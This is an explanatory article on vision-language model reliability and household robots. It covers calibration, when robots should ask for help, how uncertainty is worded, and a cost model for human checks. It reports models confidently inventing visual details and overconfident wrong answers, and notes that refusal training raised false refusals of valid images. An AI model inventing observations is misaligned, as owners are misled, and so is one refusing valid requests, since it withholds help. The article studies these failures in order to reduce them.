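A model's confidence can mean the number it outputs when asked how sure it is, or the probability it assigned internally to the words of its answer. Either can be badly wrong. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had an average internal confidence of 99.9 per cent on 2,000 questions about photographs but got only 55.6 per cent right. All 2,000 answers fell into the highest confidence group.

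Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful warning. A model that always states 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that training with VL-Calibration reduced models' calibration error but didn't make their confidence follow the steps behind each answer any more closely. The link was weakest for the visual steps.

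A more useful question is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUC, the measure used for the retina predictions, can show this too, and 0.5 again means no better than guessing. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, applied it to two small models looking at damaged photographs of food. Each condition had about 100 photographs with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL-2B did as follows when Ferdous darkened the pictures and added noise:

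| Brightness | Accuracy | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Half | 99% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 15% | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87 and 90 per cent, even when it did no better than guessing. Internal confidence looks much better than stated confidence in the first three rows, but the first two rest on about one wrong answer each. The comparison at 30 per cent brightness is stronger evidence because it includes about eight wrong answers, and the results for strong blur and glare also favour internal confidence. Neither signal was much use in the darkest pictures. The other model, SmolVLM, also failed on these, with its accuracy falling from 97 to 42 per cent.

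Blur, compression, glare and tilt had little effect on Qwen2-VL's accuracy, which stayed at 87 per cent or above, so darkness may be the main worry for a small model in a home camera. Ferdous recommends checking picture quality before the model receives the image. Software can measure average brightness with very little computation, and this check doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its reliability.

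Larger models can be better calibrated. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of large language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had calibration errors of about 0.07, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.34. Those scores don't show how any of them would do with a dark photograph.

### When the picture is missing, wrong or incomplete

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that testers often add, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates, so if a photograph of a milk carton fails to upload, the system may still give the owner an expiry date.

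A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any images. When researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to training. Suppose the training data contain 100 photographs with the question "Is the hob off?", and the answer is yes for 95 of them. A model that ignores the pictures and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 receives an average penalty of

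−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.29 bits.

A model that reads every photograph perfectly receives a penalty of zero. If there were two possible answers, each correct half the time, a model that ignored the photographs would receive an average penalty of one bit. The more predictable the answer, the less training rewards the model for using the photograph, even though the rare photograph of a hob left on is the one that matters. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

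Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, with a refusal as the correct response to the last three. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the share of unsupported answers changed like this:

| Image shown with the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
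| Wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The training also raised the share of valid images the model refused from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent. The bad images in the training data seem essential. Training on valid images alone raised the rate of unsupported answers on a development set from 45 to 96 per cent, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77 per cent. The AI judge that scored the answers tended to overcount unsupported ones, so the true rates are probably lower.

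A vision system cannot detect some mix-ups from the picture alone. If an app sends yesterday's photograph of the same hob, the image shows what the owner asked about, and only the timestamp shows that it is out of date.

Questions can also contain false assumptions. In an example from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), the question is about a magazine, but the photograph shows a folded newspaper. The model first describes the object as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then answers as if it were the magazine.

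Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni's *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer when a question about a video can't be answered. It has 1,404 pairs of simulated scenes. One version of each pair shows how a physical event ends. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the clip stops too early, or the question has no answer. Without special instructions, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 18 per cent of the unanswerable versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 per cent. When the prompt told them to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the rates rose to 64 and 83 per cent. Refusals of answerable questions rose much less, from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent for GPT-5 Pro and from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini. An owner can add this instruction to a question for free.

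Pramono and colleagues also examined the internal states of open models. A simple classifier could often predict from these states whether a question about a scene was answerable (AUC up to 0.91), even though the models usually answered when it wasn't. This fits Ferdous's finding that a model can contain a useful signal that isn't reflected in its answer. A manufacturer with access to the model could use that signal, but an owner can't.

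### Not seeing, not knowing and not using what was seen

Suppose a cat has chewed a lily on the windowsill, and the owner sends a vision model a photograph and asks whether the plant is poisonous. The model may not recognise the lily because the picture is too dark. It may recognise the lily but lack the information that lilies are dangerous to cats. Or it may detect two plants and answer about one of them without asking which the cat chewed. A clearer photograph would fix only the first error.

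In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated failures to recognise something from failures to supply facts about it. They gave four open models 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. To test recognition, they asked each model whether the picture showed the correct thing and, separately, whether it showed each of three similar things. A model passed only if it answered yes to the first question and no to the other three, which random answers would achieve one time in 16.

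If a model passed but got the original question wrong, the team asked again and named the thing. A correct answer now meant that the model had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. The ranges across the four models were:

| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise it | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only when told its name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
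| Recognised it, but was wrong even when told its name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

The best model answered 21 per cent of the plant and animal questions correctly, and 35 per cent of the others. These scores are low partly because the team dropped every question that any of the models could answer without the picture. Missing facts were the most common problem, but the recognition test may have been too easy, since a model that confirms a plant is a lily might not have named it unprompted.

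Vo and colleagues blurred and compressed pictures until the model no longer recognised the subject. A small classifier that read the model's internal numbers before the model answered could distinguish these cases from unfamiliar subjects, scoring 97 out of 100 where guessing would score about 31. It could hardly tell whether the model lacked a fact or had failed to retrieve it (53.5, where guessing would score about 50). This artificial damage may be easier to detect than a half-hidden object or an odd camera angle in a real home.

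The team then used the classifiers to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. GPT-5, a much stronger model, made the repairs and supplied the facts, so much of the gain probably comes from its knowledge.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, studied the remaining error, in which a model fails to use what it has seen. They asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. The right response was to ask which car, or give the colour of each. The table shows how often the models committed to a single answer:

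| Model | Question only | Told to list candidates first | Candidates marked in the picture | Marked, with a decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

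Under the decision procedure, the models had to inspect the candidates, judge whether exactly one fitted, and only then decide how to respond. They still answered at least 99 per cent of the questions that had a single candidate, so the procedure didn't make them overcautious. Marking the cars without the procedure made little difference for four of the five models, so the problem was mostly in how the models made the decision.

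Dai and colleagues write in their summary that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95 per cent of the time. But that figure comes from the condition in which the models were not asked for a list. When they had to list the candidates, they committed to one answer between 10 and 85 per cent of the time. The failure to use visual evidence is still common, but less so than the summary suggests.

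The team also tested whether models could identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool had already touched an object. For photographs of physical changes, accuracy averaged 27 per cent with a plain question and 80 per cent when the prompt described the right distinction to check. The researchers had taken that distinction from human labels. When three of the models had to choose it themselves, they averaged only 48 per cent. Telling a model what to check can therefore help a great deal, provided somebody knows which distinction matters for the picture.

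### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot that is told to "put the bowl in the microwave" and sees two bowls has to choose one or ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called KnowNo for deciding which to do. A language model lists the possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses these probabilities in conformal prediction, a statistical method, to produce a short list of steps that contains the right one with a chosen frequency.

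To set it up, the manufacturer collects situations for which people have labelled the right option. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the robot's list should contain the right option at least 90 per cent of the time. The manufacturer ranks the 99 situations by the probability that the model gave to the right option, from highest to lowest, and finds the one in position

(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.

Once the cutoff is set at, say, 0.30, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. When the owner says "the bowl", the model gives the metal bowl 0.55, the plastic bowl 0.38 and everything else 0.07. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the owner means. If the probabilities had been 0.80 and 0.15, only one option would have remained and the robot would have gone ahead. The robot should also ask if no option reaches 0.30.

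The guarantee is

probability that the list contains the right option ≥ 1 − permitted error rate,

here 90 per cent. It holds even if the model's own confidence is badly calibrated. A model that is 99.9 per cent confident in answers that are often wrong leaves almost no probability for the right ones. Conformal prediction would then set the threshold close to zero, keep nearly every option and make the robot ask nearly every time. Poor confidence therefore costs the owner time and patience but doesn't break the guarantee.

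Ren's team reported that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tried to reduce unnecessary questions further in *Introspective Planning* by having the model consult worked examples of similar requests before judging the options.

### Why the guarantee can fail at home

The guarantee assumes that the situations in the home resemble those used for calibration. If the manufacturer calibrated the system in bright test kitchens, the threshold may be far too lenient for a dim kitchen. In Ferdous's darkest photographs, the model's accuracy fell sharply while its confidence barely changed. A robot whose model behaved this way, using a threshold set in daylight, would keep acting without asking a question.

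Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average failure rate. Suppose a robot leaves the right option off its list in 5 per cent of 900 daytime requests and 55 per cent of 100 night-time requests. That makes 45 + 55 = 100 failures in 1,000 requests, exactly the promised rate, but an owner who uses the robot mostly at night would see a much higher failure rate.

The 90 per cent promise covers all requests, not just those the robot acts on without asking. If it asks about 40 of 100 requests and acts alone on the other 60, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 60, making 17 per cent of those actions wrong. And because the 99 calibration situations are only a sample, the true success rate across all requests for a particular robot would typically lie between about 83 and 95 per cent.

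KnowNo has a further limitation for vision because it works from a written description of the scene, which Ren's team assume includes the relevant objects. If the camera misses a glass bowl, the description may mention only the metal and plastic ones. KnowNo can include an option for "something not listed", but the model is unlikely to choose it if the two visible bowls seem to fit the request. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must give the right answer.

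Asking questions also has drawbacks. A robot that makes 40 choices a day and asks about a quarter of them interrupts somebody ten times. If the manufacturer demands 95 per cent instead of 90, the threshold might fall from 0.30 to 0.10, and the robot would start asking about the bowls with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15. Owners who get too many questions may start answering without looking. When nobody is home, the robot has to wait or call a remote operator.

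It makes sense for a robot to ask only when

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking.

If an owner would pay 10 cents to avoid a question and 20 cents to avoid getting the wrong spoon, the robot should ask only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If a metal bowl could ruin a 100-euro microwave, the robot should ask when the risk is above 0.1 per cent. A single threshold for all choices, as in the example, does not account for this difference.

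### Looking again and other checks

A robot can try to get better evidence before it interrupts anyone. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 240 simulated indoor scenes. In one set of questions, the camera's position made the smaller of two objects look larger, or made identical objects look different. Adding a second viewpoint raised the share of correct size judgements from 25 to 51 per cent. Adding a depth map to the original view raised it only to 33 per cent and also led to more answers based on the misleading appearance.

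The robot first has to detect that it needs another view. GPT-5.4 chose the most useful of five views 71 per cent of the time when asked to pick one. But it succeeded in only 28.5 per cent of cases when it had to either answer correctly from the misleading view or abstain and then choose a better one. The models could usually tell that an object was hidden, but GPT-5.4 gave the correct response, "cannot determine", only 21 per cent of the time when asked where the object was or how big it was. GPT-4o did best on these questions, at 64 per cent, but had the lowest accuracy of the eight models on answerable ones.

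In *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a robot answers a question about a building by moving through it in search of better views, and uses conformal prediction to decide when it has seen enough. Exploring takes time and battery power, and it can't help when no viewpoint reveals the answer. In that case the robot needs a sensor that measures what it can't see. A temperature sensor on the hob is better evidence that it has cooled than any number of photographs, though the household has to buy and maintain the sensor.

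Failure detectors monitor a robot while it acts. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal numbers of a vision-language-action model to estimate whether the current attempt will fail. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two detectors. One checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with one another, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. The second is useful because a robot can consistently repeat a wrong movement, which the first may miss.

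These detectors also miss some failures and raise false alarms. Suppose a robot would finish 56 of 100 chores, as Figure's did in its test, and a detector stops 80 per cent of the failing attempts and 10 per cent of the good ones. It would stop about 35 failures and 6 chores that would have gone well. Of the 59 attempts it let continue, about 85 per cent would succeed. That is a real improvement, but the owner would have to deal with 41 interrupted chores, and a warning would be of little use if it came after the robot had already dropped a glass.

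### How an assistant should describe what it saw

If an owner at work asks a kitchen camera whether the hob is off and it replies only "The hob is off", the owner can't tell how the system reached that answer. A better reply would be: "In the picture from 14:05, I can see the two front rings, and neither is glowing. A pan hides the back two. I think the hob is off, but I can't confirm it." The owner can then tell what the camera observed, what the assistant inferred and what was out of view. Someone with an induction hob would notice that the inference is weak, because those rings don't glow.

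It also helps to give the reason why something is unclear. Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, a benchmark of photographs from student housing and the surrounding city, asks models to choose from a set of such reasons, because each calls for a different response. Several of them would suit a household assistant:

| Reason | Possible wording | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | "A pan hides the back rings." | Move the pan or the camera |
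| Out of frame | "The back door is outside the picture." | Turn the camera |
| Too dark or too far away | "The label is too dark to read." | Switch on a light or move closer |
| Not visible in any photograph | "I can't see whether the water is hot." | Use a thermometer |
| Unclear which object | "There are two bowls. Which one do you mean?" | Name the bowl |

Some evidence suggests that such wording changes what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This is a reason for a vision system to say "I can't see the back rings" rather than "visibility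 is limited".

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) studied how blind people use automatic descriptions of pictures on social media. When a description didn't fit the accompanying post, people often invented details to reconcile the two. They were more likely to suspect the description when its wording stressed the chance that it was wrong rather than the chance that it was right. So "there is a 30 per cent chance that this is wrong" may protect someone better than "I am 70 per cent sure", although both state the same probability.

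Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The reply about the hob is longer than "The hob is off", so people might trust it more just because of its length. None of these experiments tested an answer that separates what was observed, what was inferred and what was out of view, so a household product would need its own test.

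What the assistant says it saw can also be false. Pramono's team examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models and found that 87 to 99 per cent contained invented visual observations. A language model that invents a pan can just as fluently write "I can see a pan". The app should therefore show the relevant part of the picture next to the claim. It should also use the camera's position and angle to calculate what was out of view, much as a field-of-view indicator does, instead of relying on the language model for this.

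Expressions of doubt help only if the system is more likely to be wrong when it gives them. An assistant that adds "I'm not sure" to every answer gives its owner no more information than Qwen2-VL did by stating about 90 per cent confidence every time, and the owner will probably soon ignore the phrase.

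## Which household tasks can be handed over, and with what checks?

When an assistant reports which rings of a hob are hidden, its owner can check them, but checking takes time. Some mistakes are too minor to justify spending a minute to find them, while others are so serious that even a careful check leaves too much risk. A short calculation can help an owner tell these cases apart.

### A rule with five quantities

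Suppose a machine does a task for its owner. The benefit, b, is mostly the time saved. The machine makes an error with probability p, and an error causes a loss L. The owner can check the work at a cost k, and the check catches an error in time to prevent the loss with probability d. The average value of handing the task over is then

without a check: b − pL

with a check: b − k − p(1 − d)L.

Keeping the task counts as zero, so the owner should keep it if both values are negative. A check is worthwhile when the losses it prevents, p × d × L, exceed its cost, k.

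The three cases below use invented figures to illustrate the rule. In each, the benefit is £5, and a check costs £1 and catches 90 per cent of errors.

| Task | Error chance | Loss per error | Value without a check | Value with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming a room | 2% | £20 | £4.60 | £3.96 |
| Putting away glassware | 5% | £60 | £2.00 | £3.70 |
| Sorting a week's medicines | 2% | £10,000 | −£195 | −£16 |

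A £1 check isn't worthwhile for vacuuming, where it would prevent an average loss of 36 pence, but it is for glassware, where it would prevent £2.70. For medicines, it would prevent an average loss of £180, but the errors it missed would still cost £20 on average, four times the benefit of handing over the task. Doing so would break even only if the machine's error rate fell to 0.4 per cent or the check caught 98 per cent of errors.

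The loss, L, should include everything that goes wrong, including the lost benefit if a failed attempt leaves the job undone. The rule uses averages, so a household that couldn't cope with a single £10,000 loss may want to avoid a risk that is acceptable under the rule. The £10,000 figure for a medicine mix-up is also an average, and no owner can know it precisely, because many mix-ups do little harm and a few could kill.

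### Who should sort the tablets and who should check?

So far, keeping the task has cost nothing, which would be true only of a person who never made mistakes. Suppose the owner makes a mistake in 0.5 per cent of weekly sorts. At £10,000 per mistake, working alone costs £50 on average. The options for the medicines are then:

| Who sorts | Who checks | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Nobody | −£195 |
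| Person | Nobody | −£50 |
| Machine | Person | −£16 |
| Person | Machine | −£5 |

The last row assumes that the machine's check is free and catches 90 per cent of errors, as the person's does, and that the person and the machine make unrelated mistakes. Under these assumptions, it's better for the person to sort and the machine to check, because the person makes fewer sorting errors.

If the machine tends to fail on the same tablets as the person (an error consistency above zero), it will catch fewer mistakes. If it caught 65 per cent of them, the average loss would be £17.50, about a third of what the person would lose alone. A vision-language model might catch even fewer, because such models count badly and readily misread unfamiliar words as common ones. But a weak check still helps if the person sorts as carefully as before and doesn't change a correct box because of a false alarm.

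### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Assuming that a person will catch 90 per cent of a machine's errors is optimistic, because people often miss rare targets and may overtrust a machine that usually works. If the person checking the medicines caught only 70 per cent, the value would fall from −£16 to −£56, slightly worse than sorting alone. For the glassware, a £1 check only has to catch more than a third of the errors to pay for itself.

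Experiments on people working with AI show how much depends on the person's own skill. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which people saw an AI system's prediction before giving their own answer. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
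|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was wrong on 27 per cent of the birds, while people and the AI together were wrong on only 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors (63 per cent). On the reviews, the two together did worse than the AI alone, so people must have replaced at least four of every 73 right AI answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

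The five-quantity rule leaves out this kind of harm. If a checker spoils a correct result with probability s, the value of checked work falls by a further

(1 − p) × s × L.

For the medicines, spoiling one correct box in 1,000 would cost another £9.80 per week on average. An owner who finds an unexpected tablet should therefore ask a pharmacist before moving it. If a robot can stop safely, a check that can only stop it is safer than one that lets a hurried person change its plan.

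The hotel reviews are closer to the typical result. Vaccaro's team combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

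A person and an AI working together usually beat either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Part of that loss may come from comparing the pair with the higher of two measured scores, which tends to be slightly inflated by luck. But luck alone would also make pairs look worse in the experiments where people scored higher, and in those the pairs did better than either alone.

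A newer analysis by the same researchers covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. But nearly all the studies were different from those in the 2024 analysis, so the new analysis is good evidence that stronger AI hasn't removed the problem.

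Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular kitchen. Most of the tasks were on a screen, and the experiments usually didn't measure time, which a household wants to save.

How people and AI share the work may matter more than how strong either is. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but it could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. At home, a robot could carry clean dishes to the worktop and leave the glasses for a person to put away, so nobody would need to watch the robot do it.

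The two analyses differ on the effect of explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither an explanation nor a stated confidence level made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI explained its answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

### What a month without mistakes shows

An owner could try to measure p by letting the robot work for a month under supervision. If it fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a clean trial rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5 per cent of the time. For 30 runs,

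(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 9.5 per cent.

So 30 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. What this means for the three tasks depends on the loss, as the worst failure rate that fits the trial shows:

| Task | Value without a check at 9.5% errors | Value with a check at 9.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming a room | £3.10 | £3.81 |
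| Putting away glassware | −£0.70 | £3.43 |
| Sorting a week's medicines | −£945 | −£91 |

A month's trial is therefore enough to hand over the vacuuming, and the glassware if somebody checks the shelf. It shows very little about sorting medicines. An owner would need 748 weekly sorts without an error, which would take more than 14 years, to establish that the error rate was below 0.4 per cent, the rate at which checked sorting breaks even.

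| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

A single failure in 30 runs changes the result a good deal, since it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. The owner can also count only the mistakes they notice. If half go unnoticed, 30 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent.

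Thirty runs in the same tidy room are also less informative than the formula implies, because they repeat nearly the same test. It is better to spread the runs over dark evenings, laundry days and visits from children. Earlier results may no longer apply after a software update.

### Floors, washing and cooking

The rule works best if the owner applies it to each part of a job. Washing clothes, for example, involves sorting, loading, choosing a programme and folding, and a mistake in folding does almost no harm.

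| Task | Costly mistake | A check that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning floors | Spreading pet waste | A glance at the floor before each run |
| Folding towels | A badly folded towel | None |
| Loading a washing machine | A wool jumper in a hot wash, or a cat in the drum | A look into the drum before it starts |
| Cooking | A pan left on the heat | A hob that switches itself off |
| Watching a child near water | Missing a child who is in trouble | None that replaces an adult |
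| Detecting falls | Missing a fall, or too many false alarms | A spoken question, then a call to a person |

Suppose a dog has one accident a month, and a robot vacuum runs daily and fails to avoid one accident in ten. It will hit pet waste on about one run in 300. If cleaning the carpet costs £150, the average loss is 50 pence per run. A special trip to inspect the floor, costing £1, wouldn't be worthwhile, but a glance on the way out might cost only 20 pence. Keeping the dog out of the room would prevent the collision without relying on the vacuum to detect the waste.

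A robot may fail at folding quite often and still be worth using. Suppose it fails to fold towels 44 per cent of the time, as often as Figure's robot failed at its chores. If a failure wastes the whole £5 benefit and unfolding the result costs another £1, each attempt is still worth an average of 5 − 0.44 × 6 = £2.36, before the cost of buying the robot, which could easily outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a robot loading the washing machine puts a £60 jumper in a hot wash 2 per cent of the time, and looking into the drum catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. Each check prevents an average loss of £1.08, barely more than the £1 it costs. But it would also reveal a red sock among white shirts, or a cat that had climbed in. When one check can catch several kinds of mistake, the owner should add up the losses it prevents before deciding that it isn't worth doing.

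Cooking is harder to hand over because some of its dangers don't show up in a picture. Neither a camera nor a person can see whether a chicken is hot enough in the middle, so somebody has to measure the temperature. A robot that reads an ingredients list could miss an allergen, so someone with a serious allergy should read the packet or have another person read it.

The best check on tasks that involve heat is a device that doesn't depend on vision, such as a hob that switches itself off. Suppose each meal the robot cooks is worth £5, but it leaves a pan on the heat once in 1,000 meals, at an average loss of £20,000. The expected loss is £20 a meal, so unchecked cooking is worth −£15 a meal. If the hob prevents 99 per cent of the losses, the value rises to £4.80 for someone who already owns one. A camera is a poor substitute because it can miss a fire and can't report one until it has started,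 while the hob can prevent it.

### A child near water, and a fall in an empty house

A check prevents a loss only if it comes in time. A child can drown quietly within minutes, so d is close to zero if someone reviews the camera's alerts 15 minutes later. No one can sensibly put the loss in pounds either. So the rule doesn't justify handing over the task of watching a child near water, however well a camera does in a trial.

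A camera could still help, but only if an adult keeps watching too. Suppose, for illustration, that the adult misses 1 per cent of dangerous moments and the camera misses 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same moment 0.1 per cent of the time. If the adult relies on the camera and goes indoors, the failure rate rises to 10 per cent, ten times the rate for an adult watching without a camera. Emptying a paddling pool or locking a gate reduces the number of dangerous moments without relying on anyone to notice them.

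Some public pools use cameras to detect swimmers in trouble. An international standard, ISO 20380, sets tests for these systems in public pools but excludes domestic ones. A certificate for a large, well-lit pool with lifeguards wouldn't show that a garden camera could do the same job.

A fall detector that misses some falls can still be much better than nothing for an older person who lives alone, because usually nobody else is watching. An automatic detector also doesn't need anyone to press a button. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor, and summoning help*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over the age of 90 for a year. Many had a call alarm, but in most of the falls that left someone on the floor for a long time, the person didn't use it.

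Fall detectors have done much worse on real falls than on staged ones. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà and colleagues, 2012) tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls from wearable motion sensors. On average, the methods detected 57 per cent of the falls. In a day's monitoring of three people, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms. The study is old and didn't involve cameras, so its figures don't describe today's products. But camera developers also tend to use falls acted out by healthy volunteers, so buyers have reason to ask for results from real falls.

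The number of false alarms can decide whether a fall detector is worth having. Suppose that once a year someone falls and can't get up, that finding them quickly avoids £5,000 of harm, and that the detector catches 57 per cent of such falls. It then prevents £2,850 of harm a year on average. If having a neighbour respond to each false alarm costs £5, one a week costs £260 a year, but three a day cost about £5,500.

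The device could reduce that cost by first asking aloud whether the person is all right, and calling the neighbour only if the answer is no or there is no answer. If this cancels nine false alarms in ten, even three false alarms a day would cost the neighbour only about £550 a year, although the person at home would have to answer about 1,100 questions. A daily phone call is still useful because it limits how long someone could lie on the floor after a fall that the detector misses.

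### What standards and European law require

An owner can't measure a very low failure rate at home, so for dangerous tasks much depends on what manufacturers must test. ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that assist people. Its 2014 edition covers physical contact between people and robots, but according to ISO (2014), it excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and robots faster than 20 km/h. The contents list from SFS, the Finnish standards body, lists separate clauses on safety-related sensing of the surroundings, navigation errors, and hazards that arise because people don't notice the robot.

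A second edition of ISO 13482 is close to replacing the 2014 edition. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, so a manufacturer that claimed to meet ISO 13482 at that point meant the 2014 edition. The new one widens the scope to service robots in both personal and commercial use. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a section on robots' autonomous decisions and actions. For this hazard and most others, it covers safe design, protective measures, information for users, and testing. Standards like this are normally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

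In the EU, binding rules come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force.

The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, apart from electrically operated furniture, if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum is therefore almost certainly excluded, but a robot mower is probably covered because the EU has traditionally treated garden machines as machinery. It is less clear whether a humanoid robot that folds towels counts as a household appliance.

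The Regulation requires the autonomous mobile machines it covers to work in an enclosed and protected zone, or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby where these could create a risk, or both. It sets no minimum detection rate, distance or light level. The rule concerns risks to people, domestic animals and the machine's safe operation, so it doesn't clearly require a mower to detect a hedgehog.

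Other requirements also affect how far a manufacturer can rely on the owner to catch mistakes. The manufacturer must first remove hazards where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A warning in the manual about glass doors would not be enough if a sensor could reasonably solve the problem. The design must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so having the owner watch every movement is a poor safety measure. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions.

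The Regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and surroundings. Someone who uses a robot's cameras to unload a dishwasher remotely does much more than that and would presumably count as a driver, to whom other rules apply. For example, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control.

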